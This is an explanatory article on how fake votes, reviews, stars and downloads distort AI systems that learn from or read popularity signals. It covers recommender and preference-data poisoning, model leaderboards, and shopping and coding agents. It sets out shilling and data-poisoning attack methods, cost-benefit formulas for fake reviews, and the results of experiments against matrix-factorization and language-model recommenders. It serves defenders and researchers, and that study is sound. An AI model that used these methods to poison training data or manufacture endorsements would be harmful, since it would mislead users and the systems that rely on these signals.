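# Fake popularity signals and the AI systems that learn from them

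## What popularity signals are and where AI systems use them

A popularity signal is a count or average meant to show how many people use, like or endorse something. Examples include votes, star ratings, download totals, academic citations and likes on a social network. People have long used these signals to pick restaurants and software. AI systems now use them too, and either learn from them or read them when making a choice. Fake activity means votes, reviews, trades or other actions meant to inflate or depress a popularity signal rather than to express a real choice. A fake account is one that somebody runs, hires or buys to produce fake activity.

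US law has a similar term, "indicators of social media influence". It appears in a rule on fake reviews that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published in August 2024. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) quotes the definition, which begins with "any metrics used by the public" to make assessments. Another law firm's summary, BCLP's *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators* (2024), lists followers, subscribers, views, plays, likes, shares and comments among these indicators and describes a broad ban on selling or buying fake ones. "Popularity signal" is a wider term that also covers software downloads, citations and the votes used to rank AI models.

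### Why a count is evidence, and when it stops being evidence

The mathematical case for trusting a crowd dates from a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose people vote between two options, one of which is better, and each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, with errors independent of other voters' errors. Then a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

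Voters' independence is easily lost. People who have never met may have seen the same misleading advertisement, and then they tend to be wrong together. Fake votes are the extreme case, because one person's decision is counted many times. If 20 fake votes for the worse option are added to those 101 honest ones, the majority is right only about 51% of the time, because the fakes cancel the honest voters' expected lead of about 20 votes. A crowd's resistance to fake votes therefore depends on its expected lead. Ten thousand voters who are each right 51% of the time also reach a correct majority about 98% of the time, but their expected lead is only 200 votes. Fakes amounting to 2% of that crowd would cancel it, compared with 20% for the smaller crowd.

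Copying makes a popularity count less informative even when nobody cheats. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain this with a line of people who each decide whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people did but not their hints. Ann's hint favors adopting, so she adopts. If Bob's hint agrees, he adopts too. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. If Bob adopts, Carol sees two adoptions, which together outweigh her own hint, so she adopts whatever her hint is, and so does everyone after her. In this information cascade, people rationally ignore their own hints, so their choices give later people no new information. A thousand adoptions may hold no more information than the first two. When hints are right 60% of the time, the line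 settles on the correct choice only about 63% of the time, however long it gets.

In this model, an attacker can start a cascade by faking the first two adoptions, as long as Carol takes Ann and Bob for ordinary customers. The effect may not last, because a little new public information can break a cascade. Ratings have a related weakness. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) models users who tend to evaluate items that already display a good average. An item with an unlucky start then gets few chances to recover, so the scores can mislead even if every rating is an unbiased opinion.

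Rewards make matters worse. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Campbell (1976) stated the principle now known as Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

Campbell's best example (reprinted in Campbell, 2011) compares two counts in Chicago, the vote and the census. The city's elections had elaborate safeguards and its census had very few, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote totals. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Similarly, the safeguards on a popularity signal say little about its reliability unless one also knows what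 people gain from a higher number.

Campbell also describes a school experiment in Texarkana that shows the other half of the law more clearly. Contractors there earned money according to pupils' gains on a test, and they taught the answers to the test. In software, buying stars corrupts the indicator, while neglecting bugs to campaign for stars from real people distorts the activity. Only the bought stars are fake, so a detector of fakes will not flag the stars won by campaigning.

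Goodhart's law, from economics, is a similar warning about measures that become targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a taxonomy of four ways a target can diverge from the goal behind it. Only one, "adversarial Goodhart", involves an opponent who games the measure. The other three can happen even when everyone is honest, so a popularity signal would still be only a rough guide to quality if every fake were removed.

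### The four entry points

A recommender system predicts what a user will like, usually from many users' past ratings or clicks. Streaming sites, for example, use one to suggest films. In a common design, the system finds people whose histories resemble the viewer's and suggests what those people went on to like. Fake accounts can exploit this by imitating real viewers. If enough accounts with ordinary-looking tastes also praise one obscure film, the system learns that people with ordinary tastes enjoy it. This is a form of data poisoning, which means placing data in a training set to change what a model learns. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, that data poisoning applies to every kind of machine learning.

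Popularity signals are also used to train language models. When a chatbot's user clicks the thumbs-up under an answer, the developer may use that click for preference training, which adjusts a language model to produce more answers like those people rated higher. A common method first trains a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Votes on some answers can therefore change answers that nobody voted on. Campbell expected a similar problem with opinion surveys, where there would be "efforts comparable to ballot-box stuffing" once respondents knew what a survey would decide. Developers can also use popularity as a filter earlier in training, for instance by keeping only the web pages that members of a discussion site voted up, or only code from projects with many stars.

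Public rankings of models also use votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site ranks the models based on all the votes. A small firm choosing a chatbot might consider only the top three. The votes therefore affect which model people choose, even if they don't change the models themselves. A developer who wants the top place also has a reason to train its model toward the voters' tastes.

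Finally, AI agents are language models that act through tools, for example by searching, buying or installing software. An agent can respond to a popularity signal that was never in its training data, because the signal is in the text it reads while it works. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a user who asks for goofy dog costumes, where ChatGPT may consider price, reviews and ease of use. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (November 2025) announced another feature, which researches across the internet to build a buyer's guide. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), researchers had agents browse a social network in the role of human users, and the prompt for each post included its counts of likes, reposts and replies.

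Coding agents are probably the most worrying case, because the software they choose may run immediately on someone's computer. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) points out that these agents select and install software packages with limited human oversight. This could make astroturfing, a centrally organized campaign disguised as independent public support, more effective against agents than against developers who check packages themselves.

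### Changing the model or changing what it reads

Poisoned training data changes what a model has learned, whereas a doctored review page or download count changes only the model's current input, so the remedies differ. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction between control of training data and control of the resources a model reads at runtime.

If an agent reads a fake review or an inflated count on a site, the site can delete the review or correct the count. The agent's next search will then be free of the fake, unless it relies on a stored copy. But the correction doesn't undo a purchase the agent has already made or remove a program it has already installed. A ranking of models is also fairly easy to repair, since its operator can discard the fake votes and recalculate the ranking.

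Removing the influence of fake votes from a trained model is harder, because deleting them from the archive doesn't change the model. The developer can retrain it without them, either from scratch or from a version saved before it was trained on them. Approximate "unlearning" methods instead adjust the model's parameters to remove the influence of particular records. Vassilev and colleagues discuss both approaches as ways to honor a person's request to remove private data, and report that exact retraining gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation. People who make such requests can say whose records to remove, but a developer must first find the fake votes, which may be very difficult in a very large training set.

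Recommenders fall somewhere in between. Many retrain often, so the effect of poisoned data can disappear at the next update once the data is removed. But by then the system has shown the promoted film to real viewers, and some have watched it. Because their clicks are genuine, the film may keep part of its advantage even after the site deletes every fake account.

### What an attacker can do, know and want

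The most familiar method is to create many fake accounts, which researchers call a Sybil attack. An attacker can instead hire real people, whose accounts have real histories and are harder to tell from honest ones. Some people do this commercially, and the FTC rule in the Federal Register (2024) includes review brokers, reputation management companies and endorsers who sell reviews for a living in its definition of a business. People can also trade favors, which may cost no money, as when two shop owners praise each other's goods or two researchers cite each other's papers. The equivalent in financial markets is the wash trade, a trade with oneself or a partner that adds volume without changing anyone's real position. An attacker can also exploit a faulty counter. A security researcher told The Stack about pushing one skill's download count past 4,000 on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-on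 skills for AI agents.

These methods leave different traces. Invented accounts are often new and often act in lockstep, with the same group repeatedly acting on the same items within short periods. Hired people may also act in lockstep, but their accounts have years of ordinary activity. Favors create suspicious reciprocity, but reciprocity also occurs among friends and close colleagues. A broken counter may leave no accounts to examine, so the only real remedy is to fix it.

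How much the attacker knows also matters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can only use the system as any customer would. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Gray-box attacks lie between, for example when the attacker knows the type of model but not the data. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. An experiment that gives the attacker full knowledge may therefore show much more damage than attacks usually cause. Even an outsider has an advantage when attacking popularity signals, though, because the count is usually public and the attacker can watch it change.

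Attackers fake popularity signals with three main aims. The most obvious is to promote something. The second is to demote something, which can be easier when the signal is an average. If a product has 100 ratings that average 4.8 stars, ten fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.82, while ten fake one-star ratings lower it to 4.45. Users can't vote against something in a download count, so the attacker has to inflate the rivals' counts or buy the victim fake downloads that are clumsy enough for the site to punish the victim. The third aim is to plant a claim, such as that a certain supplement cures insomnia, so that an AI system repeats it. This takes text as well as numbers, and the fake endorsements make the claim look widely believed.

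### How to read a detector's results

Claims about catching fakes use two percentages that are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of the fakes that a detector catches. Precision is the share of what it flags that is fake. On a site with 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them fake, a detector might catch 900 of the fakes and wrongly flag 1% of the 99,000 honest accounts, which is 990 people. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 48%, so a site that banned everyone flagged would ban more honest users than fake ones. The same detector would have a precision of about 99% on a site where half the accounts were fake, so a precision figure from a site with many fakes doesn't apply to one with few.

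Most detectors have a threshold that trades catching more fakes against wrongly flagging genuine stars. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), which looks for odd patterns among the stars given to open-source AI projects, requires at least two warning signs before it flags a star. Requiring only one would catch more fakes but also flag more genuine stars. The paper says that it identifies anomalous behavior, not verified manipulation. This caution is right because someone who opens an account and stars a project the same day may have been paid to do it, or may have joined the site because of that project.

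To tell these cases apart, researchers need to check the detector against ground truth, which is independent knowledge of which activity was fake. They have it when they planted the fakes themselves, and sometimes when a seller's records leak. A platform's list of banned accounts is a weaker substitute because it contains only the fakes that the platform's own methods could find. Recall is the hardest to measure without ground truth. Investigators can get at least a rough estimate of precision by examining a sample of flagged accounts, but the fakes that a detector missed are scattered among all the accounts it didn't flag.

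## Estimating what an attack costs and what it could gain

Most people who fake a popularity signal expect to profit from it, so a defender can estimate how tempting a target is. An attack pays when:

gain > (fakes needed × price of each ÷ share that survive removal) + expected penalty

Suppose a company wants 500 extra stars for its software project, fake stars cost $0.50 each, and the site removes half of them. The company must buy 1,000 stars for $500. If it also faces a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine, the expected penalty is $100, so the attack pays only if the 500 remaining stars are worth more than $600 to the company.

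The gain is what the attacker earns from moving the signal. A shop can estimate it from its own records, which show how much more the first product in search results sells than the tenth. Gains from theft are harder to estimate and can far exceed the cost. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026) describe a program on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, that stole cryptocurrency from people who ran it. They suspect that at least 109 of its 111 stars were fake. Published reports put the price of a GitHub star at about $0.10 to $2, so 109 would cost between $11 and $218, which the theft from a single victim could cover.

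The number of fakes an attack needs depends on how the score is calculated. A defender can find this number by adding simulated fakes to a private copy of the data until the result changes. This works for shops, recommenders and chatbot rankings. If the score is a plain average of star ratings, the defender can use a formula instead. Raising the average of n ratings from a to t takes n × (t − a) ÷ (5 − t) five-star fakes. A product with 100 ratings averaging 4.25 stars needs 50 fakes to reach 4.5, but 200 to reach 4.75.

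### What fakes cost

The cheapest fake engagement takes almost no human effort. Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga, has bought fake engagement to test how well social networks remove it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, from late 2025. The researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, then bought engagement from ten providers. For €252 they received about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views, or roughly four for a cent. This average is approximate because the same total appears for a separate test with paid advertisements. On X, €10 was enough for 156,000 views.

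Fakes that need text, such as comments, cost more than fake views. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that €10 buys about 90,000 views or 200 comments, which makes a comment about 450 times as expensive as a view. GitHub stars also cost far more than views. According to He, Kapravelos and colleagues, sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, and a batch of 50 would cost $5 to $100.

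Product reviews are more expensive still if the shop checks that reviewers bought the product. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offer a refund to anyone who buys their product and gives it five stars. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a cash commission, which averaged $6.24. Amazon passes most of the purchase price back to the seller, so the real cost of one review is:

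production cost + price × (sales tax + payment fee + Amazon's commission) + any cash commission

For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller $19.37, assuming sales tax of 6.56%, a payment fee of 2.9%, an Amazon commission of 8% and no cash commission. A sale to a genuine customer earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, a review would cost $24.37 and a sale would earn only $3, so the seller would need 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better bargain for sellers with high markups. These figures date from 2019 and 2020, but a defender can put current prices and fees into the same formula.

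The purchase requirement also gives sellers some protection from fake one-star reviews. A one-star review can lower a high average much more than a five-star review can raise it, but a rival who orders one must pay the full price of the product and gets none of it back, while the benefit is spread over every competing product. Sites that let anyone rate anything lack this protection.

An attacker who creates accounts instead of buying likes or reviews usually needs phone numbers. Many sites text a code to anyone opening an account, and sellers with large banks of SIM cards supply numbers that can receive it. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what these sellers charge for over 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge team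 attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. The global average was $0.10 for X or Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

The advertised price can understate the cost of a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another. If a buyer pays $0.26 for every attempt, a working account costs $1.24 from the first provider and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number, since platforms block many virtual ones.

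These prices can help a defender judge a platform's security. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a high account price partly as a sign of strong defenses, which makes sense because a seller whose accounts keep getting blocked has to charge more for the rest. But prices also rise with demand. The University of Cambridge reports that verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the month before national elections, probably because more people wanted accounts. A rising price is better evidence of improving security if prices on similar platforms stay flat.

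### How many fakes survive

The NATO center's experiment is useful because the researchers bought the fakes themselves, so they knew which accounts and engagement were fake. They checked the accounts after five weeks and the engagement after four.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
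| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok.)

On average the platforms removed about half the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted over half the accounts but left all of it. An estimate of an attack's cost should therefore use the share of fake engagement that remains, rather than the number of accounts a platform says it has banned.

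User reports didn't help much. When the researchers reported a sample of the remaining accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days.

The right survival rate also depends on how long the attacker needs the fakes to last. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products that had recruited fake reviewers. Half of those deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the average delay was over 100 days. A typical recruiting campaign lasted six days. A seller who wants to raise sales for a month can therefore treat most of the fakes as permanent.

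A seller who wants a lasting reputation might keep far fewer than 57% of their fake reviews, because the 43% deleted is a share of all reviews, including genuine ones. If half of a product's reviews were fake and Amazon deleted only fakes, 86% of the fakes would disappear.

GitHub's figures have a similar gap. By January 2025, 57% of the accounts in suspected fake-star campaigns were gone, compared with 3.5% of ordinary accounts that had starred projects. But the campaigns took place over five and a half years, so a defender can't tell from the 57% figure how many stars last a month. He, Kapravelos and colleagues chose not to buy stars to find out because that would fund the sellers and create spam. A platform can test this more cheaply by planting its own fakes, although sellers' accounts may be better disguised than the platform's.

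### What buyers gain

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's study has some of the best evidence on what buyers get for their money. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked products more or less at random from the Facebook groups and identified them on Amazon, which gave a sample of about 1,500. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings, sales ranks and positions in search results. When recruiting began, the products' average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and the median product already had 45 reviews, so the buyers were generally not selling new or badly rated products.

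In the first two weeks after recruiting began, the weekly average rating rose by about 0.11 stars, the number of new reviews a week nearly doubled, and products moved up in Amazon's search results, with their position number falling by about a third. The ratings slipped back within two to four weeks, but the better search position lasted at least two months after recruiting stopped. The fake reviews thus seem to have kept helping products in search after new ones stopped arriving.

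The researchers estimate that sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, but this rise is a poor measure of the gain from the campaigns. It includes purchases by the fake reviewers, which makes the gain look too large. Sales were also falling before the campaigns, so the sellers might have sold fewer than 16 units a week without them. Many sellers cut prices and bought advertisements at the same time, which could explain part of the rise.

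To isolate the effect of fake reviews, the researchers used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around then, and got little benefit because the purge removed so many of the reviews. The researchers compared these products with about 1,300 others whose sellers had also recruited reviewers, but at other times, and had kept the reviews.

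The products that kept their reviews had a sales rank number about 31% lower than they would otherwise have had (a lower number means more sales). The paper gives 45.5% because it reads its logarithmic estimate in the wrong direction. Part of the 31% difference arose because products that lost their reviews fell in rank. The products that kept theirs improved by about 16% from their own starting point.

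The unlucky group is small, at 74 products, and started recruiting just as the pandemic was disrupting online shopping. The analysis adjusts for anything that affected all products in a given week, but not for a shock that hit those 74 harder. When the researchers pretended the purge had happened four weeks later, also during the pandemic, they found no difference between the groups, which eases this concern. The evidence that fake reviews raise sales is therefore fairly strong, though the size of the effect is less certain.

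Sales declined after recruiting stopped, and the share of one-star reviews rose. It rose most for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after recruiting ended, more than 20% of their new ratings were one-star. This is evidence against the common defense that fake reviews help good new products get noticed. If the products had been good, genuine customers would presumably have kept the ratings up.

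Fake stars may be a worse investment. He, Kapravelos and colleagues found that fake stars promote a project for less than two months, and that about 70% of the software packages linked to suspected campaigns had no other open-source package depending on them. But weak projects may be the most likely to buy stars, so the second figure doesn't show that the stars failed. An attacker spreading malware also doesn't need lasting popularity.

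### The legal penalty

The FTC's rule took effect on October 21, 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices, including buying or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, offering rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative, and buying or selling bot-generated followers or views. A star rating without text counts as a review. The refunds offered in the Facebook groups would clearly break this rule. The law firm Benesch notes that buying or selling fake followers and similar indicators breaks the rule only if the business knew or should have known they were fake. Another law firm, KJK (2026), emphasizes that the maximum penalty of $53,088 applies to each violation.

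The UK's ban on writing or commissioning fake reviews, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, took effect in April 2025. The Act also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court. Unlike the American maximum, this limit doesn't grow with the number of fakes.

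Enforcement has been slow to start. The FTC announced warning letters to ten companies on December 22, 2025, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. The conduct involved included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, according to KJK. At that point, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, as DLA Piper (2025) noted. The FTC accused the company in that case, Growth Cave, of making false claims about earnings and using testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked for it.

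More cases followed in 2026. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties. Inside Privacy reports that the company allegedly used fake online listings to pose as a local repair business while employing no technicians. LexBlog (2026) mentions a settlement with TruHeight over alleged violations of the same rule.

The largest sum so far is the $100 million that the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay in November 2026, which the FTC will use to compensate consumers. But the allegations about reviews concerned suppressing negative ones, as CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (2026) explains, and the settlement also covers late deliveries and poor customer service. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that Shein was also accused of making misleading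 claims about the origin of cotton, and quotes the company's statement that it admits no liability. The settlement shows that a large retailer can face a serious bill, but it is little help in estimating the likely fine for buying 50 reviews.

Regulators elsewhere are looking at platforms as well as sellers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) reports that the UK authority has opened several investigations into some of the largest companies. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against it.

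A defender can estimate the expected penalty by multiplying the likely fine by the chance of being fined. That chance seems tiny. In 2020 He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found about 23 active Facebook groups on an average day, each with about 568 requests for reviews. That makes about 13,000 requests a day for Amazon alone, compared with a handful of American cases in two years, though many of the requests were duplicates. Many sellers are also hard for the FTC to reach. Of the products whose sellers the researchers could match to US trademark records, 84% came from sellers in China. Payments can be hard to trace too. When the NATO center's team paid its ten providers in cryptocurrency, Latvia's financial intelligence unit could reliably trace only four of the payments.

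### A worked example

The $25 product from the earlier example, which costs $15 to make, has 100 ratings averaging 4.25 stars. To reach 4.5, the seller needs 50 fake five-star reviews that stay up. If 57% survive, the seller must buy 88, which cost $1,704 at $19.37 each.

Suppose the higher rating brings in 300 extra sales to genuine customers, worth $8 each. The 300 is a guess, which a real shop would replace with an estimate from its own sales records. The gain is $2,400, so without any penalty the seller makes $696 after costs and would break even at 213 extra sales.

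The table below varies the survival rate and the chance of a penalty. It assumes that a court counts each purchased review as a violation and imposes the maximum US penalty for each one.

| Share surviving | Reviews bought | Profit with no penalty | Profit with a 1 in 10,000 chance | Profit with a 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56 | $1,316 | $1,018 | −$1,657 |
| 57% | 88 | $696 | $229 | −$3,976 |
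| 25% | 200 | −$1,473 | −$2,535 | −$12,091 |

With no penalty, the attack becomes unprofitable once fewer than about 40% of the fake reviews survive. A 1 in 1,000 chance of the maximum penalty makes it unprofitable even if 90% survive. Removing reviews also increases the seller's exposure to penalties, because a seller who loses more fakes has to buy more, and each purchase is another violation. In theory, the expected fine per review exceeds the review's $19.37 price once the probability of the maximum penalty is above about 1 in 2,700.

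The table exaggerates the threat to a small seller. The maximum fine for 88 reviews is about $4.7 million, but a seller whose business is worth $50,000 can lose only $50,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it all costs that seller $50 on average, so the attack is still profitable at 57% survival. The survival rate matters more than the fine for small sellers and for those beyond the regulator's reach. The fine could matter much more to a large company with money to lose, if the company believes the threat.

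A platform can also penalize sellers itself, and make its penalties far more likely than a fine. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio point out that Amazon didn't seem to lower the search positions of products that had recruited fake reviewers, and suggest that it could. Suppose the product normally sells 16 units a week, earning $128. Removing it from search results for six months would cost the seller $3,328 if that stopped all sales. With a one in four chance of being caught, the expected cost would be $832, which is more than the seller's $696 profit.

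## Testing a recommender that learns from ratings and clicks

A recommender starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. On a film site, a cell might hold the star rating a user gave a film, or a 1 if the user clicked on it. Most cells are empty. The recommender predicts the missing values and shows each user the films with the highest predictions. An attacker can't normally edit other people's rows, but anyone who opens an account adds a row and can fill it in freely.

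Researchers call methods that work from this table collaborative filtering. According to *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025), industrial recommenders still rely mainly on these methods despite recent interest in language models, particularly when cutting a huge catalog down to a shortlist.

### Comparing similar users

Suppose Maya hasn't seen a film. The site finds people with similar tastes who have rated it, and works out whether they liked it more or less than they usually like films:

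predicted rating = Maya's average + sum of [similarity × (neighbor's rating − neighbor's average)] ÷ sum of similarities

Similarity here is a correlation, so it is close to 1 when two people rate the same films above and below their own averages. In this example, Maya's average is 3.5 stars, and only two real people with similar tastes have rated the film.

| Neighbor | Similarity to Maya | Neighbor's average | Rating of the film | Difference |
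|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user 1 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Real user 2 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Three fake users | 0.7 each | 3.6 | 5 | +1.4 |

The prediction is 2.4 stars with only the real neighbors, and the three fake users raise it to 3.9. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about Maya, because fake accounts that rate well-known films roughly as most people do will resemble many real users, probably including her.

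Some sites compare films instead of people. They predict Maya's rating by taking a weighted average of her own ratings of similar films, so a fake account can't add its five-star rating directly to the average. It can only raise the prediction by making the film look more similar to ones Maya loved, which is harder because the similarity of two films depends on everyone who has rated both.

### Matrix factorization

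Matrix factorization describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. One of a film's numbers might turn out to measure its humor, and the user's matching number might measure how much they enjoy humor, though nobody labels the numbers. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds the results. For a user with the numbers (2, 1) and a film with (1.5, 0.5), the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 stars.

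Training chooses the numbers that minimize this objective, as Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, state it:

Σ (r − u·v)² + λ (Σ‖u‖² + Σ‖v‖²)

The first sum covers every rating r in the table, and u·v is the predicted rating, computed from the user's numbers u and the item's numbers v. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes large values in u and v, which keeps the model from fitting a few ratings too closely.

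Suppose the model's two numbers measure a taste for horror and a taste for romance, so horror fans are (1, 0) and romance fans are (0, 1). A film has 20 ratings from each group, averaging 3.2 stars in both. If λ is tiny, the film's best numbers are the two averages, (3.2, 3.2). Now ten fake users with the viewing histories of horror fans give it five stars. The horror number rises to (20 × 3.2 + 10 × 5) ÷ 30 = 3.8, while the romance number stays at 3.2. The film's overall average rises only to 3.56, so a defender who watches that average will underestimate the effect on horror fans.

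Clicks need a different objective, because a missing click doesn't mean that someone dislikes an item. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, use a common one that compares pairs. For each user it takes an item they clicked and an item they didn't, and minimizes:

−log σ(score of clicked item − score of other item)

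The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the full objective adds a penalty on large numbers, as before. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the clicked item leads by 3. A fake account that clicks on the promoted item therefore creates one comparison for each item it didn't click, and each comparison trains the model to rank the promoted item higher.

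### How the attacks developed

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested two simple kinds of fake profile on about a million ratings from MovieLens, a film site their research group runs. Random profiles rated films at random around the site's overall average. Average profiles rated each film around that film's own average, which many sites publish. Both gave five stars to 22 chosen films.

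Adding 100 average profiles to 7,463 real users raised the number of chosen films in a typical user's top 40 from 0.57 to roughly 11 when the site compared users, but only from 0.24 to about 0.5 when it compared films. Even 25 profiles raised the predictions for the chosen films by a full star on average when the site compared users. Yet the average error across all predictions never rose by more than 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched only accuracy could easily miss the attack.

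An internal reviewer of the paper suggested that the attack worked so well because the site compared each user with only 20 neighbors, who are easy to displace. When Lam and Riedl increased the number to 500, the system became slightly easier to manipulate. Random profiles meant to make the chosen films appear less often had the opposite effect when the site compared films rather than users.

These profiles rated every film on the site, which would have made them easy to spot. Bandwagon profiles, which Mao and colleagues credit to Mobasher and colleagues, instead give high ratings to a few hits. Because many real people have rated those hits, a fake user who likes them resembles many real users.

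In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) used optimization instead of rules of thumb to design fake ratings. Their white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, calculates which fake ratings would do the most damage while still resembling normal behavior. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), one of their attacks tries to make the whole system inaccurate. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) focused on the lists that users see, and looked for the real users with the most influence over whether a chosen item appears in them. Later attackers trained their own copy of a recommender to practice on, so they no longer needed inside knowledge.

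### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually report exposure, the share of real users whose recommendation lists contain the promoted item. Mao and colleagues tested whether an attacker can promote an item with very few accounts. Their fake users link a hard-to-promote item with an easier one, so that interest in the easier item carries over to the harder one.

Two other teams attacked recommenders built on language models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, attacked a model that reads a customer's history as text. They rewrote the titles of five of the least popular items and added fake users. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, attacked a model that generates a code for the next item a customer might want. They compared random fake histories that ended with the promoted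 item against versions that also had a popular item just before it.

| Experiment | Recommender and data | Fake share | List length | Rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Matrix factorization, Amazon books | 0.05% (5 accounts) | 20 | 0.38 points |
| Mao and colleagues | Matrix factorization, Amazon books | 0.1% (10 accounts) | 20 | 1.14 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | Language model, Amazon beauty products | 2% | 10 | 0.03 points |
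| Zhang and colleagues, random histories | Language model, Amazon industrial products | 1% | 10 | 0.1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, popular item added | Language model, Amazon industrial products | 1% | 10 | 43.3 points |

The 43-point rise applies only to customers whose most recent item was the popular one. If that describes one customer in 1,000, average exposure across the site rises by only about 0.04 points. But those may be the customers a seller wants to reach. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, with 0.5% fake histories, a metal clamp moved from outside the top 50 to the first recommendation for a customer whose last item was a digital caliper. The effect was smaller on other data, at 34 points for office products and 10 for short videos. Recommendations for everyone else stayed about as good as before, which makes this attack hard to see in sitewide figures.

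The results from Mao and colleagues also depend on which readers are counted. Ten fake accounts reached 1.14% of a group of readers with similar tastes, but 0.40% of a random third of readers. With five accounts, exposure in the random group was about 0.01%. On MovieLens, exposure was 0.38 percentage points higher with one fake account, but this could be noise because two baselines without fake accounts differed by 0.46 points (5.36% and 5.82%).

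Zhao and colleagues nearly quadrupled the exposure of the beauty products they promoted, but the starting exposure was so low that this added only three appearances per 10,000 lists. On data from the book site Goodreads, the promoted books never reached a top-ten list. The outcome of an attack depends heavily on which item the attacker promotes and what the fake histories connect it to, so using a language model doesn't in itself make a recommender safe or unsafe.

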